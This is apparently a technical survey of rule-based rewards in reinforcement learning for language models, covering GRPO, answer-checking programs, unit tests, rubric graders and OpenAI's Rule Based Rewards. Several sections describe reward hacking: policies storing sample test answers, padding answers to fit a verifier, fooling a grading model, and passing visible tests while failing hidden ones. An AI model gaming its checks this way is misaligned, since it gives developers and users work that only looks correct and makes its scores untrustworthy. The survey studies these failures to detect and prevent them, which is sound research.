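# Implicit rule-based rewards in reinforcement learning for language models: design and known failure modes

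## Rewards, rules, and what makes a rule implicit

A rule-based reward scores a language model's response by checking it against rules. The check may be a short program that compares the response with a known correct answer, or a second language model that answers yes-or-no questions about the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces responses and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The best-known alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score comes from a model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer.

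Rules are appealing because people can read them, but the written text rarely determines every score. A grading model has to interpret the text, a program checks only what its code can detect, and some rules exist only in the habits of the people who supplied the data. "Implicit rule-based reward" is a convenient label for a reward in which part of the rule being applied is unwritten. It is not a settled term, and researchers also use "implicit" in other senses.

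### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training as a simple loop. The training system takes a prompt from a dataset, and the policy generates one or more responses. A reward function scores each response, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights. This loop often repeats for thousands or millions of batches.

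Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In simplified form, the optimiser then changes the weights $\theta$ as follows:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to that response. The gradient term gives the direction to move the weights to make the response more probable. The factor $\Psi$ is the only information the optimiser receives about the response's quality. A positive value makes the response more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. If one response reaches 77 by correct addition and another by two errors that cancel, both get the same $\Psi$.

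Most versions of the loop also include a penalty for drift. The system keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from it. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write the full objective of RLHF as

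$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( \pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \right)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. The lower it is, the further the policy can move from text the starting model would have produced to increase its reward. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common since developers began training reasoning models on answers that a program can check, and that many such set-ups turn it off entirely.

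### Where the score comes from

In RLHF the reward function is a preference reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one, and developers fit a model to many such choices. The standard fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that assumes each item has a hidden strength. If response $A$ has score $r_A$ and response $B$ has score $r_B$, their strengths are $e^{r_A}$ and $e^{r_B}$, and the probability that a judge prefers $A$ is its share of the two strengths added together. This simplifies to

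$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \quad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Lambert explains that developers usually build the reward model by taking a language model and adding a small output layer that produces a single number. Training then minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected comparisons, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change this loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores, and it doesn't explain why a response was preferred.

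A rule-based reward is easier to take apart. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form for a rubric, that is, a list of weighted criteria:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Each criterion $c_k$ has a score $s$ and a weight $w_k$, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The prime-number check is the simplest case, with one criterion and a score of 0 or 1.

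The training algorithm can treat all these numbers alike. A common choice for rule-based rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy generates a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The advantage replaces $\Psi$ in the update. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used a group of 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

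Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small difference in reward as much influence as a large one. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the successful response gets an advantage of about 1.73. If four responses instead satisfy nearly every criterion and score 0.92, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, the best one also gets an advantage of about 1.73. Should the gap of 0.02 come from a grader's preference for a certain phrase, that preference affects the policy's weights as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer did in the first group. When all four responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Under GRPO, a criterion's stated weight is therefore a poor guide to its influence, which depends on whether the criterion gives the responses in a group different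 scores. An unwritten rule can do this even when the written ones do not.

Some researchers omit the division by the standard deviation. Lambert describes one such variant, Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. This removes the bias towards prompts with little variation in reward, but it weakens the signal from hard problems that only one or two responses in the group solve.

### Three ways a rule can be implicit

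Some rules are implicit in people's choices, and researchers identify them only later. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report a case from OpenAI in which some annotators ranking responses to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Nobody had written a rule that a good response contains a US number, but a reward model trained on those rankings could learn one. Researchers can also infer rules from choices deliberately. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, had a language model propose written criteria that would explain observed preferences, and their procedure settled on a stable set after 70 pairs of responses.

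In other cases the grader supplies the rule while interpreting a vague instruction. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on feedback from other models, uses general guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful". Mu and colleagues object that this leaves the grading model a lot of discretion. Suppose a user asks about the safe dose of a painkiller. One response gives the dose and the other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. Which is less harmful depends on whether withholding information counts as a harm. The guideline doesn't specify this, so the grader's training determines the choice. Replacing the grader with a newer model may therefore change the effective rule even if the written guideline stays the same.

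A rule can also arise unintentionally from how the check works. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a function returning the nth Fibonacci number. A program tests whether the function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1, and 55 for input 10. A function that stores those three values and fails on every other input would also pass, so the reward enforces only three entries of the sequence. A person who thinks to look can find this kind of gap by reading the tests, which is an advantage over rules that a grader learned in training.

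One reward can contain all of these. For example, one language model can write a rubric from past preferences, and another can apply it through a program with a fixed output format. Unwritten rules can enter at each stage.

The word "implicit" has a different use in the literature on preference reward models. Xie and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry reward model an "implicit parameterization" because its criteria are stored in the network's weights, and they contrast it with an explicit one made of readable rubrics. Shan and Shao likewise describe the move to rubrics as a shift from implicit to explicit rewards. The same survey also uses the word more narrowly, in a table that marks the general principles behind the criteria as "implicit" for eight of nineteen methods, including several that write a new rubric for every prompt. These usages are compatible as long as one keeps track of what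 is implicit. A preference reward model has no written rule, while an implicit rule-based reward has written rules, or a written check, that account for only part of the score.

### Reward hacking

Any of these gaps may be harmless. They become a problem when training raises the score by moving away from what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$. The true reward expresses what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the one that training uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

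$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In words, moving from the one policy to the other improves the score and makes the behaviour worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the two rooms at 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is also incomplete, but it is safe here because no choice of rooms raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Omissions are safe in this setting if everything omitted is worth no more, taken together, than any single item on the list. Few rubrics for open-ended writing could meet that condition, because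 a factual error that no criterion mentions can easily matter more than a missing detail that one does.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. By this standard, practically every rule-based reward is hackable, and so is every preference reward model. This means that hacking is possible, but a developer cannot tell from the definition whether it will happen in a particular training run.

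Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to practice. They start from a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of that base policy, which excludes scores that had nothing to do with the goal in the first place. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it, $\pi^{*}_{\text{proxy}}$, does worse than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition compactly:

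$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^{*}_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

In one traffic-control experiment, self-driving cars were trained to maximise average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times, so it looks like a fair measure of traffic flow. After training, that correlation broke down and true performance was worse than before training.

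This definition also explains why the penalty for drift helps, since the correlation holds for text like the base policy's and may fail elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that maximising the proxy minus a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. They recommend a chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that each policy visits, which prevented hacking better in their experiments than the usual KL penalty on actions. A developer who turns the penalty off relies on the reward staying accurate however far the policy drifts. Lambert considers models robust to this kind of over-optimisation when the reward is an exact check in mathematics or code. Wang and colleagues are less confident, since a check of the final answer gives full marks to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

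*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a rubric score can rise without any real improvement. In verifier failure, the grader misapplies a sound criterion. For example, a criterion might require a medical answer to state the maximum daily dose and warn against alcohol, and the grader might mark it as met when the response gives the dose but doesn't mention alcohol. In a rubric-design limitation, the grader can be right on every item, but the rubric is incomplete. A response that includes both the dose and the warning but also invents a side effect can still earn full marks if no criterion penalises false statements.

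To tell errors in the grader's verdicts from errors in the rubric, they used a panel of three stronger language models. If the panel applies the same rubric to the same responses and rejects what the training grader accepted, the grader's verdicts are wrong. The rubric is at fault when strong graders prefer one response with it and another without it. They treat the panel as a better reference but do not claim it is always right.

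The distinction matters when fixing a reward, because a better grader corrects wrong verdicts but doesn't add a missing criterion. The distinction is harder to apply to vague rules. A verdict can only be wrong if the rule is definite enough to have a right answer, and two careful graders may disagree about which response is "less harmful" without either being wrong.

### From Sparrow to rubric rewards

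DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow was an early attempt to put written rules into the reward. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided the goals of helpful, correct and harmless conversation into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Participants tried to make the model break one rule at a time, then judged whether it had. The researchers used these judgements to train a rule reward model, which predicts whether a response breaks a given rule, and combined it with preference reward models during reinforcement learning. Participants who tried to make the finished system break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

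The rules in Sparrow were explicit, but the system learned how to apply them from people. Raters sometimes disagreed about what counted as a violation, and the rule reward model learned their interpretations along with the text of the rules. The list of rules was deliberately incomplete, and Glaese and colleagues wrote that it needed substantial expansion before real-world use. They also found that their methods could amplify unfairness between social groups even as the model followed the rules better.

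The next year OpenAI removed the human raters from this part of the process. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) described "rule-based reward models", which were copies of GPT-4 used as classifiers, with written instructions and no task-specific training. Each classifier received the policy's output, a human-written rubric and, optionally, the prompt. Under one rubric, the classifier chose among four descriptions of the output: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as an evasive one), a response with disallowed content, or a safe response that did not refuse. The system rewarded the policy for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe.

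OpenAI used these classifiers to supplement RLHF because underspecified instructions to human labellers could leave the model producing undesirable content on some prompts and refusing harmless requests on others. The finished GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That figure reflects all the changes between the two models, so it does not isolate the effect of the rule-based rewards.

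Mu and colleagues later developed the approach at OpenAI by splitting safety policies into individual yes-or-no statements for a grading model. Meanwhile, rules that a program could check became central to training for mathematics and code, especially after OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Rubrics offered a way to extend this training to tasks without an answer key, which include most writing, medical advice and scientific explanation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the change as replacing the "rule-based verifier" with a language model that acts as judge. The paper uses "rule-based" only for programs, but this report also counts a rubric as a set of rules.

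Interest in these rewards grew quickly, and seventeen of the nineteen methods in Shan and Shao's table date from 2025 or 2026. Shan and Shao attribute the interest to criteria that people can read and adjust, and to rubrics that can be revised as the policy changes. In 2026 researchers also began to study systematically how these rewards fail. Some built test environments with deliberately biased graders, and others tried to keep the policy from training against a fixed rubric by dropping a random part of it at every step. *RubricArmor* (October 2026) argues that existing defences act during training and leave the faulty rules in place, so it repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins.

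## Rules checked by a program

The simplest rule-based reward uses a program instead of a grading model, such as one that checks a sum of primes. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and use it mainly for mathematics and code. The program applies the same test every time, which removes the grader's discretion, but its code can still enforce rules that nobody intended.

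### From response to reward

Suppose the prompt asks how long a train takes to travel 240 km at 80 km/h, and the answer key is "3 hours". The prompt also tells the policy to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around text. The program copies the contents of the last box in the response, normalises the text, for example by removing spaces and dollar signs, and compares the result with the key. A basic program checks whether the two strings are identical, while a more elaborate one parses both as mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the policy writes "3 hours" in its last sentence but leaves out the box, it gets 0.

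*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known use of this design. To train R1-Zero, the experimental model that came before R1, DeepSeek added two rewards with equal weight:

$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward checked the boxed answer to a mathematics problem, or ran a program against test cases. The format reward checked whether the policy had placed its reasoning between two tags. If each reward is 0 or 1, a wrong answer with the tags scores the same as a right answer without them. This matters mostly at the start of training, because once every response in a group has the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out of the GRPO advantages.

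Neither reward scored the reasoning itself, yet R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. For general requests without an answer key, DeepSeek trained R1 against reward models fitted to another model's preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because it had found that longer training against them could lead to hacking.

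DeepSeek's R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and the accuracy reward did not discourage this. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the model's reasoning that were in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

Programs can check many other instructions, such as a word limit. To check "answer in at most 100 words", a program might split the response at every space and count the pieces. A hyphenated phrase then counts as one word, so the policy could bring a 104-word response within the limit by adding hyphens. Training therefore enforces a limit on pieces of text between spaces, which only approximates the written limit on words.

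### Correct answers that the program rejects

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often answer-checking programs, or verifiers, misjudge responses. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected two responses to each problem, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response matched the answer key. In a separate check on 1,000 examples, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators. The researchers then tested three widely used verifiers on responses from a strong open reasoning model.

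More than 99% of the answers these verifiers accepted were correct (their precision), but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers (their recall). Recall dropped to 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset. The correct answers they rejected often differed from the answer key only in form. For example, a verifier may not recognise "180 minutes" as "3 hours", or 90° as 0.5π in a geometry problem.

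The verifiers' recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve and that the verifiers' rules handle badly. They compared different models rather than following one policy through training, but the same problem would probably arise as a policy learns to solve harder problems. The verifiers did even worse outside mathematics, with recall below 0.6 on a set of general science questions.

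Seemingly minor settings in a checker can have large effects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an audit of four configurations of common mathematics verifiers. Given rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key, one configuration accepted 53.8% and another 95.2%. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, so 12,001 would pass for 12,000. Anyone training a model with that checker would probably not have read this tolerance rule.

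A wrong rejection can do more damage than a missing point suggests. Suppose the policy solves the train problem correctly four times and writes "3 hours" in three responses and "180 minutes" in the fourth. A strict verifier gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{1 - 0.75}{0.433} \approx +0.58 \quad \text{(three times)}, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.75}{0.433} \approx -1.73$$

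The advantage applies to the whole response, so the update makes all of the fourth response less likely, including its correct reasoning. The update pushes against that response three times as hard as it pushes in favour of each of the others. If the verifier had accepted all four, every advantage would have been zero. The policy therefore learns from this group only because of the error, and it learns to give durations in hours.

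Whether such errors are serious depends on whether the policy can respond to them. Gupta and Joshi start with errors that strike at random. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the verifier rewards an incorrect response and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. The average gap in reward between correct and incorrect responses then shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A verifier that rejects 14% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one has a $J$ of 0.86. As long as $J$ is positive, training should still move in the right direction, only more slowly. Lv and colleagues, whose experiment the survey summarises, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed when they reversed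 the rewards on only 30% of questions.

Format errors depend on how the policy writes its answer, so training can steer the policy around them. The survey describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. In another case, a policy learned to append a box to its responses to pass a popular verifier. The implicit rule in these rewards is to write the answer in a form the program can read. This is often harmless, and a developer may even want answers in a predictable place. It does harm when the program can't read a valid form, because training then discourages the correct work that came with it.

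Huang and colleagues tried to recover these lost rewards with a hybrid verifier. The rule-based program checks every answer first, and a small language model then checks only those the program rejects. This keeps the program's reliable acceptances and limits calls to the language model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each kind of verifier. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the rules alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. The hybrid's 2.3-point gain over the rules alone took 25.7% more training time. TinyV, a similar design that Gupta and Joshi describe, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more time per step.

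These gains are useful but small, considering how many correct answers the rules reject. Training with the rule-based verifier alone gave most of the improvement over the starting model. The second check also brings back a grader with its own weaknesses. When Huang and colleagues used a model they had fine-tuned for checking, the policy learned to fool it.

### Unit tests as a reward

For code, the usual check is a set of unit tests, like the three that checked the Fibonacci function. Passing them shows only that the program is right on the inputs tested. A set that covers few inputs therefore tends to fail by accepting incorrect work, unlike answer matching, which mostly fails by rejecting correct work.

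In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how this affects training. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and a later project added about 105 more for each. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 exercises with the same settings, using the original tests to reward one copy and the added tests to reward the other. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and then with two other small models.

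In the main experiment, the original tests accepted 2,821 responses that the added tests rejected. Zhang audited these responses and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others were rejected because of quirks in the added tests, so a larger set of tests isn't automatically a perfect reference. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But when Zhang evaluated both copies of the model on new exercises, the one trained on the added tests scored only 0.20 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

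Zhang attributes this to errors that predate training. The untrained model already produced the same wrong programs, and the rate at which the tests rewarded them didn't grow over 400 steps. Training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the policy to look for weak tests. The result may not hold for stronger models or longer runs, since all three models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and the exercises were short.

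The gap between passing the tests and working correctly is much larger on long tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately, and could revise their code as often as their budget allowed. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in a single query.

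The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates that marked the start of the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in project size. The largest gap was 21 points on projects of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those of over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it predicts the gap only roughly. The visible tests guided the agents' revisions much as a reward guides training, although the experiment didn't update the models' weights.

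Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) does not treat passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as evidence of hacking in itself. An honest attempt can contain a bug that the visible tests miss. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because better tests help in both cases, but only hacking suggests that the reward has changed how the policy approaches the task.

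Inspecting the code can help separate the two. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 700 solutions from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Sixty contained signs of test gaming, mostly stored answers to the sample cases, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. In total, 134 solutions failed. Gaming was common among failures on this benchmark but almost absent among successes, so it did little to inflate the final score.

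Even a thorough set of tests covers only part of what a developer wants. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers of real software projects would not have accepted roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result is better evidence of what the tests omit than of what the agents could do.

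Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that tests from real projects often check one particular change and can reject other valid solutions. If a test calls a helper function by a name that isn't in the task description, the reward implicitly requires that name, and the policy can use it only by guessing or remembering it.

### What a gain in accuracy shows

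Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that a policy getting better at mathematics while training on a correctness reward doesn't necessarily mean that the reward taught it mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO under several rewards and measured the change on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | What earns 1 | Gain in percentage points |
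|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A match with the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | A match with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | A match with a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, with no rule involved, produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The effect depended heavily on the model. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers usually did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

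Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its responses. Before training, 65% of its responses included code, which it could not run, and these responses were correct far more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share above 90%. The researchers got much of the same benefit without training by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

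Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, a limit on how far training can move the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) from its starting value. With a typical limit of 20%, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability at 1.2 times its starting value and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. If a token starts at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only stop decreases. Random pushes therefore tend to raise the token's probability. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance between runs.

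*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 test problems before, so training may have made it better at recalling their answers. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, the figure for both was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged performance.

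The evidence of memorisation is strong, but the new problems were long calculations, unlike the varied problems in MATH-500, so a lack of improvement on them doesn't prove that the earlier gains were all memory. The memorisation and clipping explanations are also compatible, since clipping could strengthen any response that the model already favours, including a memorised one. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation by analysing which layers of the network trigger memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its probabilities, without extracting information from the reward. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

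More recently, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy differed sharply between the two versions. Since neither the rewards nor the strings carried any mathematical information, the instruction must have made the difference, by prompting behaviour that random updates could then reinforce.

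A random-reward run is therefore a useful control, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends including one. In the paper's own experiment, rewarding correct answers raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 points more than random rewards did. That 7.7-point difference is a rough measure of what the rule itself contributed. The correct reward had a clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems were too recent for the models to have seen.

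Some reported gains don't reflect better answers. If an evaluation program misses correct answers from the untrained model, training can raise the score just by changing where the answers appear. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official results for the same models and found discrepancies.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect on published models trained on mathematics. In one example, the untrained model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model puts the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but a program that reads only boxes credits only the second. When Lyu rescored the same responses with a program that could read either form, 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter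 models. When language models read the responses instead, 77% disappeared.

The effect was close to zero on free-form mathematics problems, because the untrained models already boxed nearly all their answers. It was also almost absent in a 32-billion-parameter pair from a different training method, so the 82% discount does not apply to every result. Lyu's check is easy to run, however, because it requires only the saved responses and a second program to score them.

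## Rules split into yes-or-no questions for a grading model

A program can count the words in a refusal, but judging whether the refusal lectures the user takes a grader that reads the response. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate when answering narrow questions, such as whether a response contains an apology, than when rating a response against a whole policy. Their method, Rule Based Rewards, therefore splits a safety policy into yes-or-no questions and combines the answers with a formula.

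### From a policy to propositions

The method starts with a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which gives the right type of response for each category. For their experiments, Mu and colleagues wrote a simplified content policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Each of these areas has a category for acceptable requests that resemble harmful ones. Under criminal advice, for instance, the model should refuse to write malware but agree to summarise a news report about a crime.

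The behaviour policy has three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. In a soft refusal, which is for users who talk about harming themselves, the model acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods. The model should comply with all other requests.

The researchers then wrote 21 propositions, which are statements about a response that are either true or false. The same proposition can count for or against a response, depending on the response type:

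| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the model can't comply | Required | Desired | No effect on class |
| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | No effect on class |
| Uses judgmental language | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | No effect on class |
| Refers to a safety policy | Undesired | Undesired | Undesired |
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |

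The "class" is an overall grade for the response. The five classes are ideal, minimum acceptable style (the right behaviour with flaws in style), unacceptable (the wrong behaviour, but logical and without disallowed content), illogical, and disallowed.

### From probabilities to a score

For each proposition, the grader receives a description of the policy, a few worked examples and an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". The system estimates how likely the proposition is to be true from the probabilities the grader assigns to the two words, not from the word it outputs.

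The system then estimates the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it and rescaling the five results to sum to 1. Multiplying treats the propositions as independent, although an apology and a statement of inability usually occur together.

All these probabilities are features, written $\phi_i$. A hard refusal has 20 of them, 15 for propositions and five for classes. The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the score from a preference reward model:

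$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \phi_i(x,y)$$

The preference reward model, $R_{\text{rm}}$, was trained on helpfulness comparisons that included no unsafe requests. On a harmless request, the rules can penalise a refusal while $R_{\text{rm}}$ scores the quality of the answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a similar split for harmless prompts, but simply averages the scores from a preference reward model and a grader that checks for refusals.

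Basing the reward on the grader's probability keeps information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested this by asking a grader whether each response to a harmful prompt meaningfully helped cause harm. One version of their reward was 1 minus the grader's probability of harm. The other was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so responses with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.45 scored the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on groups of eight responses. With the yes-or-no reward, all eight responses scored the same in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, so those groups provided no learning signal. With the probability reward, this happened in 70–75% of the groups.

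Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 28.7% of the requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The rate fell to 4.0% and 15.3% in two runs with probabilities, and to 16.3% and 16.7% in two runs with verdicts. These results vary too much between runs to support a firm conclusion on their own. Results from a separate safety classifier were clearer. Harmful responses that the grader had confidently passed became more common with verdicts and less common with probabilities.

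Lee and colleagues also showed why a safety score needs to be paired with a measure of helpfulness. Their basic reward penalised harmful answers and needless refusals but did not otherwise measure quality. The two Llama policies trained on probabilities won only 23% and 34% of comparisons with the original model. Adding a helpfulness score on harmless and general prompts raised their win rates to 59% and 53%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same addition recovered most of the loss, but the policy still did slightly worse than the original model.

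### Fitting the weights

Mu and colleagues determined how much each feature counts by fitting weights to examples that a language model had written for the purpose. They collected about 6,700 safety-related prompts and generated four responses to each. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, and one response with the forbidden content. Automated graders, including those for the propositions, checked each response for the intended traits, and the system regenerated any that lacked them. The written rules then set the ranking of the four responses.

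The researchers tuned the wording of the questions using only 518 human-labelled responses. Of these, 268 were to requests the model should comply with, 132 to requests that called for a hard refusal and 118 to requests that called for a soft refusal.

The fitting procedure takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and minimises a hinge loss, which is zero only when the better response leads by at least one point:

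$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\right)$$

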